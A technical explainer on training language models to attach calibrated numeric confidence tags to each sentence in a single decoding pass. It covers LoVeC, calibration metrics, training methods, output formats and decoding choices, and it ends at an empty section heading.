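# Getting a language model to state facts and calibrated confidence in a single decoding pass

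## What a confidence value beside a statement means

A language model can immediately follow a factual statement with a number for how likely the statement is to be true. Researchers call this number verbalized confidence, or a confidence tag for short. Language models write falsehoods (hallucinations) as fluently as truths, so a reader or another program could use trustworthy tags to tell which sentences need checking.

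The most fully documented system of this kind is LoVeC, from the University of Cambridge. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes a paragraph on Stiff Person Syndrome that one of the trained models wrote on request. Each of its six sentences has a confidence tag from 0 to 10. The model wrote that the syndrome is a rare autoimmune disorder with muscle stiffness and painful spasms (8), that a dopamine deficiency causes it (4), that it mainly affects the trunk and limbs (8), and that doctors commonly treat it with antibiotics against an underlying bacterial infection (2). It also wrote that diagnosis often involves testing for antibodies against the enzyme glutamic acid decarboxylase and recording the muscles' electrical activity (7), and that benzodiazepines, baclofen and immunotherapies can ease the symptoms, although there is no cure (9).

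The sentences tagged 4 and 2 are false. Tohidian, Comtesse and colleagues (2026) explain in *Botulinum Toxin Treatment of Stiff Person Syndrome* that the disorder comes mainly from antibodies that leave the nervous system short of GABA, a different neurotransmitter from dopamine, and that doctors treat it with benzodiazepines and immune therapies. Zhang and colleagues label only these two sentences, but the medical literature supports the other four in substance. For instance, the case report *Recurrent Tachycardia, Abdominal, and Chest Pain* gives the same two diagnostic tests. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the labels are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.

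### How the tag comes about

A language model handles text as tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding, which Zhang and colleagues use, always picks the most probable token. A decoding pass is one left-to-right run from the first token of the output to the last. A policy is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible next token a probability.

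LoVeC generates the confidence tag in the same pass as the sentence. The model finishes a sentence, writes a marker, a number and a closing marker, then goes on to the next sentence. The sentence is already in the preceding text when the model computes the number, so the method needs no second answer or query. The model produces the number the same way it produces words, so an 8 appears because the token "8" had the highest probability at that point. Training has to tie the 8 to the truth of the sentence, because this mechanism doesn't.

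The confidence value is separate from the probability of the sentence's tokens. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that a claim with many possible wordings can have a low probability in each of them, however certain the claim is. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model may also have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

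### Confidence in a statement, uncertainty about a question

Zhang and colleagues use "uncertainty" only for the spread of a model's possible answers to a question, whereas confidence applies to the question and one particular answer.

An experiment by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, makes the difference concrete. They drew 30 answers per question from a model and took the share of correct ones as the probability that the model "knows" the answer. If 20 of the 30 are right, the value is 0.67, and it stays 0.67 whichever answer the model happens to give. A good confidence value would be high beside the 20 right answers and low beside the 10 wrong ones. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) separates the same two targets and calls the share of correct answers the expected accuracy. A reader with one answer on the screen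 needs the value for that answer. (Sampling methods begin with the spread, and have to convert it into a score for each statement.)

The tag should also be judged separately from the quality of the text. In LoVeC's task, a false sentence with a low tag counts as a success because low confidence is appropriate for a false sentence. A model that wrote only false statements and tagged each of them 0 would be perfectly calibrated but of little use.

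### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence of 0.8 beside a statement means that, of all the statements the model tags 0.8, about 80% should be true. A single statement is either true or false, so 0.8 cannot be exactly right for it. Calibration is the agreement between the stated confidence and the share of statements that are true. Discrimination is how well the tags separate true statements from false ones, regardless of the tags' absolute values.

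Both affect the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness. A lower score is better. For the medical answer, with the tags divided by ten, the squared differences are 0.04, 0.16, 0.04, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, so the Brier score is 0.38/6, or about 0.063. The mean confidence is 0.63, close to the accuracy of 0.67 (four true sentences out of six).

AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement has a higher tag than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half, so random tags give 0.5 on average. Four true and two false statements make eight true-false pairs. The lowest tag on a true statement is 0.7 and the highest on a false one is 0.4, so the true statement has the higher tag in every pair and AUROC is 1.0.

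If the model had tagged every sentence 0.67, its confidence would match its accuracy on average, but the tags would not help a reader decide which sentences to distrust.

A second printed example from Zhang and colleagues fails in the opposite way. It is an answer about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the 1993 US Supreme Court decision on expert testimony, and its sentences are tagged 9, 10, 8, 9, 5 and 10. Two of them are again false. One, tagged 5, claims that every US state had to adopt the Court's standard. The other, tagged 8, claims that the ruling gave the evaluation of expert evidence to a panel of scientific advisers. The ruling gave that task to the trial judge, as the answer's last sentence states.

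| | Medical answer, printed tags | Medical answer, every tag 0.67 | Legal answer, printed tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Brier score | 0.063 | 0.222 | 0.152 |
| ECE, one bin per tag value | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.84 | undefined | 0.85 |

In the legal answer, every true sentence has a higher confidence tag than every false one, but the tags are too high overall. A reader who rejects every sentence tagged below 0.6 rejects both false sentences in the medical answer but accepts the false legal claim about the panel of advisers. Raising the cutoff to 0.85 would reject that claim, but also three true medical sentences. AUROC does not measure this problem because it depends only on the order of the tags.

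Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, a later rescaling that preserves this order can repair calibration but cannot change AUROC. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence across the models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for a separately calibrated measure. No order-preserving rescaling of the stated confidence could close that gap.

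### Binned error, graded correctness and rank order

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the usual summary of calibration. The standard recipe, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights according to bin size:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / n) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

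Here n(b) is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total number of predictions. ECE depends on the choice of bins. For the six medical sentences, it is 0.03 if they all share a single bin and 0.23 with one bin per tag value. Some researchers use bins of equal width, while others, including Kadavath and colleagues, use bins with equal numbers of predictions, so ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable.

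The constant tag has the best ECE in the table. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a model that gives its average accuracy as its confidence for every example can look well calibrated even though those values carry no information about errors. The Brier score is less misleading here. A constant tag equal to the accuracy a has a Brier score of a × (1 − a), here 0.222, and any useful tag should score lower. Because this benchmark depends on accuracy, comparing Brier scores across models with different accuracies requires care. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the stated confidence of 15 frontier models with a baseline of 0.1875, the score for random guesses among four options with a constant confidence of 25%. Several models scored worse than this baseline despite reasonable accuracy, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

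A decomposition due to Murphy shows where a Brier score comes from:

Brier score = reliability error − resolution + outcome variance

Reliability error is the mean squared gap between each tag and the share of true statements at that tag. Resolution measures how far those shares spread around the overall accuracy, a, and outcome variance is a × (1 − a). For the constant tag, reliability error minus resolution plus outcome variance is 0 − 0 + 0.222 = 0.222. For the printed medical tags, it is 0.063 − 0.222 + 0.222 = 0.063, so they have some calibration error and as much resolution as the labels allow.

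*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the pattern on real data. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.036 and a behavioral consensus signal had an ECE of 0.043, which are too close to establish a difference. The consensus signal had more than twice the resolution. The pooled ECE figures come from somewhat different sets of questions for each signal, which weakens the comparison a little.

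A sentence in a long answer can be partly right, so in LoVeC a fact-checking model compares each sentence with retrieved evidence and grades it from 0 to 10. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single confidence value is ambiguous when text can be partly right. A value of 0.7 may mean a 70% chance that the text is entirely correct, or certainty that it is 70% correct.

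Their remedy is to ask for a whole distribution, one probability for each level of correctness s. ECE(s) compares the probability given to level s with how often answers actually land on that level, and ECE-M adds up the results, weighted by the frequency of each level:

ECE-M = Σ Pr(s) × ECE(s)

Zhang and colleagues use ECE-M for LoVeC, although a LoVeC tag is a single number, not such a distribution. Their ECE-M figures are best compared with one another, not with those of Huang and colleagues.

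Plain AUROC also doesn't work with graded labels, because it requires true-or-false labels. Zhang and colleagues instead use the Spearman correlation, which ranks the sentences once by confidence and once by factuality, then correlates the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no monotonic relation, and −1 means the reverse order. On true-or-false labels, the correlation stays below 1 even for perfect separation when the confidence tags vary within a class, because all true sentences share one factuality rank. This is why the table shows 0.84.

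Their results include a case similar to the constant tag. On WildHallu, a set of questions about entities that came up in real chatbot conversations, the untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an ECE-M of 6.0% and a Spearman correlation of only 9.1%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the correlation to 51.1% but worsened the ECE-M to 15.2%, so anyone choosing by ECE-M alone would have kept the untrained model.

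### Why six sentences prove little

The medical answer was chosen as an illustration, and it could not establish calibration even if it had been selected at random. Only two of its sentences are tagged 0.8, so the share of them that are true can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, none of which matches the tag. If all six tags were correct probabilities, this pattern of true and false sentences would occur about 19% of the time. A model whose high tags were always too low could also produce it.

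The error of an observed share shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. Estimating a share near 0.8 to within five percentage points, at the usual 95% level, takes about 250 independent statements with the same tag value. Statements from the same answer are hardly independent, so more are needed.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows how sample size affects the ECE. The researchers drew 100 random subsets of each of several sizes from a dataset of 771 items and computed one model's ECE on each subset. The ECE averaged 0.263 with a standard deviation of 0.038 for subsets of 50 items, and 0.240 with a standard deviation of 0.008 for subsets of 500. Small samples made the ECE look worse as well as less stable, since chance gaps between confidence and accuracy within the bins count as error. The standard deviation at 500 probably understates the variation between independent samples,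 because subsets that large overlap heavily.

### Three ways to train the tag

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs token by token. For confidence tags, the examples are sentences, each followed by a confidence value based on a fact-checker's grades.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs and raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the other, without a separate reward model. In LoVeC, the two outputs in each pair contain the same sentences with different tags.

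*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model generates several outputs for one prompt, a reward function scores each, and training makes outputs that score above the group's average more likely. LoVeC's reward increases as the tags get closer to the fact-checker's grades. The logarithmic form of this reward is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

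### History

In 2022 Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions to state its confidence in words or numbers after each answer. On questions with several correct answers, a type absent from training, its Brier score was 0.220, against 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division it only matched the constant guess (0.155 against 0.153). The same year Kadavath and colleagues showed a model its own answer in a second query and used the probability it assigned to "true" as the confidence. Both groups scored one answer at a time. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) moved to long texts but expressed confidence within the prose, where a program has trouble extracting it. LoVeC, which Zhang and colleagues first posted in May 2025 and published at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, has the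 model state a numerical confidence for each sentence of a long answer.

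## Choosing the output format: unit, scale and position of the confidence

LoVeC puts an integer confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. A developer could choose differently on three points: how much text one score covers, what form the score takes, and whether it comes before or after the text. Each choice changes what the score means, so the developer has to make all three before any labelling or training.

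### One value for an answer, a sentence or a claim

A single confidence value for the whole output suits a question with a short answer, such as a name or a date. It is of little use for a paragraph that mixes true and false sentences, because the reader cannot tell which sentences are doubtful. A program can also compute a whole-answer value from the values for smaller units. Zhang and colleagues averaged the sentence tags in each passage and compared the results with the fact-checker's average grades. On WildHallu, where the DPO-trained Llama model tagged a fixed text, the Spearman correlation was 73.1% for passages and 60.4% for single sentences. Errors in single tags partly cancel in an average, which may explain much of the difference.

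An average like this estimates how much of the answer is true. The tags in the medical answer on Stiff Person Syndrome average 0.63, so about four of its six sentences should be true. If the six tags were independent probabilities, the chance that the whole answer has no errors would be their product, about 0.03. A developer who wants the model to state its confidence that the whole answer is correct has to define and train that separately.

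Zhang and colleagues chose the sentence as a compromise. A sentence tag locates an error more precisely than a value for the whole passage does, and the model doesn't need an extra step to break its text into claims. But a sentence often contains several facts.

### What one tag on three facts means

Suppose a sentence gives a person's birthplace, profession and year of death. The model's confidence is 95% for each of the first two and 30% for the year. If the three facts are independent, the chance that the sentence is entirely correct is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.27. The expected share of correct facts is (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.30) / 3, or 0.73. A confidence tag of 3 or 7 would therefore be defensible, but the reader couldn't tell from either one that the year needs checking.

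LoVeC's prompts contain both interpretations. Zhang and colleagues instruct the model to rate how certain it is that the sentence is factually correct, but instruct the fact-checker to grade the sentence's details, with 4 to 6 for a mix of accurate and inaccurate information. One example sentence for the fact-checker states that Albert Einstein developed the theory of relativity as a professor in Zurich and received the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for it. The prize was for his explanation of the photoelectric effect, and the example grade is 6. A model that detected this error and followed its own instructions would tag the sentence 0, giving a squared error of 0.36 against the grade when both are scaled to 0–1.

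The grades are not simple proportions of correct facts either. Another example sentence, graded 2, correctly dates the Great Fire of London to 1666 but claims that the fire destroyed nearly half of the city's modern skyscrapers.

LoVeC's reward depends on how close the tag is to the fact-checker's grade, so a trained tag of 7 is best read as a predicted grade of 7. A developer who needs the probability that every detail in a sentence is right can label a sentence true only if all its details are true, and use the same labeling rule in training and testing. Asking the model for one fact per sentence also reduces the ambiguity and still takes a single pass, but it makes the prose choppy.

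### Claims first, prose afterwards

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, instead use atomic claims, short statements that each contain one checkable piece of information. In their system, CURE, the model uses the first part of its output to reason about the request, collect candidate claims and note its doubts about them. In the second part, it lists the claims, each with a confidence value between 0 and 1. In their biography example, a date the model could not verify gets 0.3. Since the claim contains only the date, the reader knows what the 0.3 refers to.

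Users rarely want a list of claims as their answer, so CURE needs a further prompt to turn the claims into connected text with the confidence values beside them. A program can drop low-confidence claims before this step. The model generates the claims and their confidence values in one decoding pass and the prose in another, so CURE is not strictly single-pass. A program that only needs the facts, for instance to fill a database, could stop after the list.

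Rewriting the list as prose also adds a risk, because a claim's confidence value remains valid only if the new sentence makes the same claim. Liu and Wang check the listed claims directly, so their accuracy and calibration figures apply to the list rather than the final prose.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CURE's confidence values had an AUROC of 0.667 on FactBench, 0.669 on LongFact and 0.676 on biographies. Liu and Wang's baseline, which calculated each claim's confidence from the untrained model's token probabilities, had AUROCs of 0.541, 0.591 and 0.691, so CURE was clearly better on the first two datasets and slightly worse on biographies. They attribute the baseline's good calibration on biographies to uniformly low confidence on a dataset where most of its claims were false. That could explain the baseline's lower ECE and Brier score there, but not its higher AUROC.

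These figures do not show that claims are a better unit than sentences, because neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liu and Wang compare the two units with the same model, data and training, and their metrics differ. The choice depends more on how the output will be used. Sentence tags fit a system that must deliver readable text in one pass. A confidence value for a single fact may be worth a second generation step when someone will act on that fact, such as a dose or a date.

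### Integers, decimals, words and special tokens

An integer scale from 0 to 10 has only eleven values, but the rounding costs little. If a statement is true with probability p and the model states c, the expected Brier score is:

p × (1 − p) + (c − p)²

Rounding to the nearest tenth moves the stated confidence c by at most 0.05, so it adds at most 0.0025 to the expected Brier score of a model that would otherwise state the true probability p exactly. By comparison, LoVeC's best sentence-level Brier score on WildHallu was 0.041, with a trained version of Google's Gemma-2-9B-It. The coarse scale matters mainly at its ends. For example, probabilities of 0.96 and 0.999 both become 10, so a program cannot accept only statements that are at least 99% likely to be true.

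Decimals remove this limit in principle, but how fine the scale is in practice depends on the training examples. When Liu and Wang correct the confidence values in CURE's training examples, they aim for more than 0.8 for claims that the evidence supports, about 0.5 where the evidence is inconclusive, and close to 0 for unsupported claims. A model trained on such examples mostly learns three levels, however many decimal places the format allows.

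A language model also has to learn the order of any numeric scale, because "8" and "9" are separate tokens with no built-in order. Zhang and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible confidence tags after a true sentence about King's College, Cambridge. The supervised model's most probable tag was 10, but its next most probable was 0. In the GRPO-trained model, the probabilities decreased in exact order from tag 10 to tag 0.

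The model must also keep to the format. Zhang and colleagues found that their models often failed to do so when only prompted, so they began with a round of supervised fine-tuning. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that 2% to 20% of outputs from an untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters lacked a valid confidence value, depending on the benchmark.

Human readers understand ordinal words such as "unlikely" or "almost certain" without explanation, but a program needs a table that assigns each word a probability, and readers may disagree with the table. A short fixed list of words keeps the conversion simple but makes the scale coarser.

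A developer can also add a special token to the model's vocabulary and train the model so that the token's probability after a statement tracks whether the statement is true. Self-REF and GrACE use trained confidence tokens. The program reads the probability directly, so the confidence is continuous and doesn't depend on how the model writes numbers. However, this requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces restrict. The confidence is also lost when someone copies the answer, unless the program prints it alongside the text.

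### Linguistic Calibration: confidence for a reader

The most natural place for confidence is in the sentence itself. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Stanford researchers trained Llama 2 7B to write phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of" in its paragraphs. Free prose has no separate confidence value that a program could compare with the truth, so they defined calibration through a reader, who gets a question and the model's text and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The model is linguistically calibrated for this reader if those probabilities are calibrated.

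The training data come from trivia questions with known answers. Another language model turns each question into a request for a paragraph on the topic. Training then has two stages.

The supervised stage gives the model some ability to express confidence. The base model writes many paragraphs for the same request, and another language model merges them into one, with confidence statements that reflect how often each claim appears. If 90% of the paragraphs name the band Alt-J as the answer and 5% name Blur, the merged paragraph should give Alt-J high confidence and Blur low confidence. The researchers then fine-tune the base model on the merged paragraphs, so that it learns to write in one pass what had required many samples.

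Reinforcement learning follows. The model writes a paragraph, the reader uses it to forecast the answer to the original trivia question, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer y:

reward = log f(x, z)[y]

f(x, z) is the reader's forecast. Suppose a paragraph leads the reader to give 60% to condition A and 30% to condition B, and B is correct. With natural logarithms, the reward is log 0.30, or −1.20. If the paragraph had left the reader almost certain of A, with only 1% on B, the reward would be −4.61. The log reward is a proper scoring rule, so when the model doesn't know which of several plausible answers is right, it earns a higher expected reward by spreading probability over them.

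During training, two fine-tuned models replace human readers, who would be too slow. One extracts the possible answers from the paragraph, and the other gives each a probability. A penalty discourages forecasts whose probabilities do not add up to 1, and a second keeps the trained model close to its supervised starting point.

The researchers tested the linguistically calibrated model with human and simulated readers, telling both to ignore what they already knew about the answers. They compared it with a version of Llama 2 7B that they had trained by reinforcement learning for correctness alone. On trivia questions, readers made much better calibrated forecasts with the linguistically calibrated model, with equal or better accuracy. With simulated readers, this also held for science and biomedical questions.

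The model also did better on biographies of 500 people, a task it was not trained on. Even the supervised stage alone gave higher accuracy there than training for correctness. The researchers attribute this to less precise claims, which are easier to get right, so the accuracy gain comes partly from a loss of detail. These results date from 2024 and come from a small model that newer ones have long surpassed, but they remain important early evidence that a reward based on readers' forecasts can calibrate long text.

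One paragraph in a sample biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne contains "75% confidence", "50% likelihood", "I believe", "uncertain" and "certain", a mixture that is hard for a program to interpret. The 75% applies to his work as chief designer for Formula 1 teams like Ferrari and McLaren, so the reader again cannot tell which part is doubtful. To score the biographies, the researchers had the language model Claude 2 split them into claims and assign each a probability. For phrases without a number, Claude 2 used a list of probabilities that people had given in an earlier study. Any mistake in this conversion affects the measured calibration.

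### LoGU: hedges in place of claims

In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a simpler kind of verbal confidence, in which the model either states a fact plainly or writes that it is unsure. They identify two failures. In uncertainty suppression, the model states false claims without expressing doubt. In uncertainty misalignment, it expresses doubt in the wrong places, for example about facts it could have given correctly.

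They address the two failures with different training examples. A fact-checker splits each of the model's answers into atomic claims and labels them. To counter suppression, GPT-4o rewrites false claims as hedges, such as "I am not sure when [a person] was born", and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce these hedged answers. To counter misalignment, GPT-4o also writes a badly hedged version, which hedges true claims and leaves false ones unchanged. DPO then trains the model to prefer the well-hedged version to the original answer, and the original to the badly hedged version.

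On biographies, the share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's plain claims that were true rose from 51.9% to 71.4%, and the average number of false ones fell from 20.4 to 4.84. Both figures exclude hedged claims, so part of this gain came from the model making fewer plain claims.

Yang and colleagues also tested the hedges by turning each hedged claim into a short question, such as when a company was founded. They counted a hedge as justified if it concerned a specific detail and the model answered the question wrongly. On biographies, 70.9% of the hedges were justified, compared with only 47.5% on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics. More than half of the LongFact hedges were therefore about facts the model could supply, or were too vague to count. Supervised fine-tuning alone had reached 44.8%, so DPO reduced misalignment but left much of it in place.

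The hedge also omits the model's best guess. A reader who learns only that the model is unsure of a birth date has no date to look up. With a confidence tag, the model can state the date and give it a confidence of 2.

Hedges and verbal percentages are easy to read and stay with the text when someone copies it. Numeric tags interrupt the reader, but a program can extract them with a simple rule, compare them with a cutoff and hide them without changing the sentence. Zhang and colleagues left Linguistic Calibration and LoGU out of their comparison because verbal confidence does not suit automatic scoring, so their results do not show whether verbal confidence is less well calibrated.

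Converting numerical confidence to words is much easier than the reverse. A fixed table can turn a tag of 7 into "probably", whereas recovering a number from free prose takes another language model. If both people and programs use the output, it makes sense for the model to write numbers and for the program to display words if readers prefer them.

### Confidence after the statement or before it

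LoVeC places its confidence tag after the sentence it rates, so the model can take the finished sentence into account. CoCA, a system from Li and colleagues, writes a confidence value between 0 and 1 before the answer. Since no answer exists yet, the value estimates how likely the model is to answer the question correctly. The training target for this value is the share of correct answers in a group sampled for the same question.

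Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 6 of 10 tries. On this try it gives a wrong answer, and it can recognize the mistake once the answer is in the text. The right confidence before the answer was 0.6, which gives a squared error of 0.36. After the answer, a good value would be low, say 0.1, which reduces the squared error to 0.01.

Over all ten tries, a constant 0.6 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. If the model instead states 0.9 after each right answer and 0.1 after each wrong one, the Brier score falls to 0.01 and AUROC on these ten answers rises from 0.5 to 1.0. This improvement is possible only if the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it can't, 0.6 is the best confidence it can state in either position.

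What the confidence means also depends on the decoding rule. CoCA measures the success rate over randomly sampled answers. Greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt each time, and that answer is either right or wrong, so a success rate of 0.6 over random samples does not describe it.

Putting confidence first lets a program send a hard question to a stronger model, or stop, before the original model writes its answer. Li and colleagues compared CoCA with two methods that need the answer first, all on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. RLCR trains the model to answer and then state its confidence. Majority voting samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and uses the share in the largest group as the confidence.

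| Method | Measure | Math | Code | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Tokens to confidence | 9,549 | 1,996 | 1,685 |
| | AUROC | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| | Accuracy | 54.4% | 79.3% | 32.9% |
| RLCR | Tokens to confidence | 840 | 209 | 122 |
| | AUROC | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | Accuracy | 49.0% | 74.5% | 25.2% |
| CoCA | Tokens to confidence | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | AUROC | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
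| | Accuracy | 49.9% | 77.5% | 29.0% |

Li and colleagues report that CoCA reduces the number of tokens used for a confidence value by more than 92% in every category. Compared with RLCR, the reduction is 98.8% for math and 95.3% for code, but just under 92.0% for factual questions (9.75 tokens against 121.78). Compared with majority voting, it is over 99% in every category.

These counts include only the tokens up to the confidence value, and a user who wants the answer still has to wait for it. Suppose the confidence value takes 10 tokens, the answer takes 112, and the program stops after the confidence value on 30% of factual questions. Putting the confidence first then uses an average of about 10 + 0.7 × 112, or 88 tokens, which is about 28% fewer than the 122 used when the answer comes first. If the program never stops early, both orders use the same number of tokens.

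CoCA's average AUROC on math is 0.12 below RLCR's, although Li and colleagues call the two methods' AUROC values broadly comparable. Most of this gap comes from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two sets of only 30 competition problems each. CoCA answered just one AIME 2025 problem correctly, so its AUROC of 0.57 there depends on the rank of that one answer. On the two larger math sets, the methods tie at 0.66 (GSM8K) and RLCR leads by 0.91 to 0.86 (MATH-500). CoCA's AUROC on math is therefore plausibly a little lower than RLCR's, but the averages exaggerate the difference.

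On factual questions, CoCA had a slightly higher AUROC than RLCR, even though it gave its confidence before the answer. This is consistent with the example of the ten tries, because the benchmarks contain questions of varying difficulty, and a model can separate right from wrong answers fairly well by recognizing which questions are hard. The two methods also use different rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

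CoCA's tests involve one final answer or program per prompt. In a long factual answer, the sentences don't each answer a separate question, so a confidence value placed before a sentence would have to judge a claim that the model has not yet chosen. Confidence tags for individual statements therefore belong after the statements. A value placed before the whole answer is better suited to deciding whether the model should attempt it at all. A developer can use both, with one value at the start of the text and a tag after each sentence.

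## Decoding: the action space, the objective and the use of the tag

Once the format is settled, a developer still has to decide how to turn next-token probabilities into sentences and tags, and how to act on the tags. For a query q, LoVeC's output y is a sequence of pairs:

y = (s_1, c_1), (s_2, c_2), …, (s_n, c_n)

Here s_i is the i-th sentence and c_i is its confidence tag. Zhang and colleagues define two tasks. In free-form tagging, the model writes both the sentences and the tags. In iterative tagging, the model is given the sentences and only adds a tag to each one in turn. Iterative tagging suits text that must stay unchanged, and it lets researchers compare models on identical sentences.

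The two tasks differ in their action space, the set of outputs the model can choose from at each step. In free-form tagging, this is the whole vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3) at every position, including the tag's. In iterative tagging, it is only eleven scores.

The probability of a complete output is a product with two factors for each pair:

p(y | q) = ∏ p(s_i | q, past) × p(c_i | s_i, q, past)

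"Past" stands for all earlier pairs. The first factor is a product over the tokens of the sentence, and the second is usually the probability of a single token, the score. The formula omits the markers around each tag, which are also tokens. Since the sentence comes first, a low score cannot remove it. The sentence and its tag then become part of the past for every later pair.

### What greedy decoding maximizes

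In free-form tagging, LoVeC chooses each output token y_t as follows:

y_t = argmax π(v | q, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), over all tokens v in the vocabulary

Here π is the policy, and argmax picks the token with the highest probability. The rule for iterative tagging has the same form but covers only the scores:

c_i = argmax π(c | q, (s_1, c_1), …, (s_(i−1), c_(i−1)), s_i), over c in {0, 1, …, 10}

The first formula is greedy next-token choice, although Zhang and colleagues present it as an objective that the output maximizes. Neither formula contains the truth of the sentence, the fact-checker's grade or the gap between confidence and correctness. Calibration comes only from training, which changes π. With the same greedy decoding, GRPO training raised the Llama model's Spearman correlation on WildHallu from 9.1% to 57.0% in iterative tagging.

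Suppose the model can continue with sentence A, which has probability 0.6 and would get a tag of 4, or with sentence B, which has probability 0.4 and would get a tag of 9. If we treat each sentence as a single choice, greedy decoding picks A. The tag doesn't affect this choice because the model hasn't computed it yet.

Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable complete output. Suppose the tag 4 has probability 0.5 after A, and the tag 9 has probability 0.9 after B. The pair (A, 4) then has probability 0.30 and the pair (B, 9) has 0.36. A search over complete outputs would choose B because its pair is more probable, and would still choose B if the two tags changed places. To favor an answer for its higher confidence, the decoding rule has to treat the tag as a number.

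Under such a rule, the system could generate several candidate sentences and keep the one with the highest tag. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar for medicine and law, where a system could restrict its output to high-confidence statements. Generating several candidates requires more decoding, so the method no longer takes a single pass. Choosing the highest tag also favors sentences whose tags are too high by chance. If ten candidates are each 50% likely to be true, and the model tags each of them 3 or 7 at random, at least one will almost certainly get a 7, but that sentence is still only 50% likely to be true. The rule also favors safe, uninformative sentences unless it separately rewards content.

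### The most probable score or the average

Greedy decoding takes the mode of the tag distribution, meaning the most probable score. A program that can see the probabilities of all the scores could use their average instead. Suppose the probabilities are 0.35 for a score of 2, 0.25 for 3, 0.20 for 4 and 0.20 for 8. The mode is 2, or a confidence of 0.20. The mean is:

(0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 + 0.20 × 8) / 10 = 0.385

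The mode ignores the 20% probability that the model gives to a score of 8. Which value is better depends on how errors count. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the mode is best when only an exact match counts, the median for absolute error, and the mean for squared error. *TRACT* (2025) likewise notes that standard decoding implicitly minimizes the number of inexact answers. Under that criterion, a 3 and an 8 are equally wrong if the right score is 2.

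The Brier score is a squared error, so it favors the mean. If the four probabilities correctly describe the grade that a fact-checker would give, the expected squared errors are:

| Confidence stated | Value | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.385 | 0.048 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.056 |
| Mode (greedy decoding) | 0.20 | 0.083 |
| Score drawn at random from the distribution | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.097 |

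The last row matters for systems that sample their text for variety. They can sample the sentence but choose the tag greedily, which avoids the additional error.

In practice, the gains are smaller than in this example. Lukasik and colleagues asked Google's PaLM-2 models to rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. Averaging 16 sampled ratings instead of decoding greedily reduced the root mean squared error from 1.078 to 1.028 in the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 in the largest. They found that the benefit generally shrinks as models grow.

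They also computed the average from the probabilities of eleven fixed ratings, which is closer to averaging over confidence tags. The accuracy of this average depends on the quality of those probabilities. With FLAN-T5, another Google model family, the error fell in the small and large versions but rose from 0.713 to 0.741 in the extra-large one.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, tested averaging on confidence itself. They had Qwen3-32B classify short texts from four datasets and state a confidence from 0 to 100. Their main measure was the average accuracy of the remaining answers as a user rejects more and more of the least confident ones. Averaging over the digits raised this measure from 0.713 to 0.736 and AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670, so it ranked the answers slightly better. Calibration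 hardly changed, with ECE going from 0.235 to 0.234.

Averaging used no more tokens than writing the confidence did, or about 1.7 times as many as the label alone. Sampling four answers and averaging their stated confidence was about as good, at 0.734, but used 6.8 times as many tokens as the label alone. These results come from an untrained model that gave one label per text. Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so their results don't show whether averaging would improve a tag the model has already learned to calibrate.

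### What averaging requires

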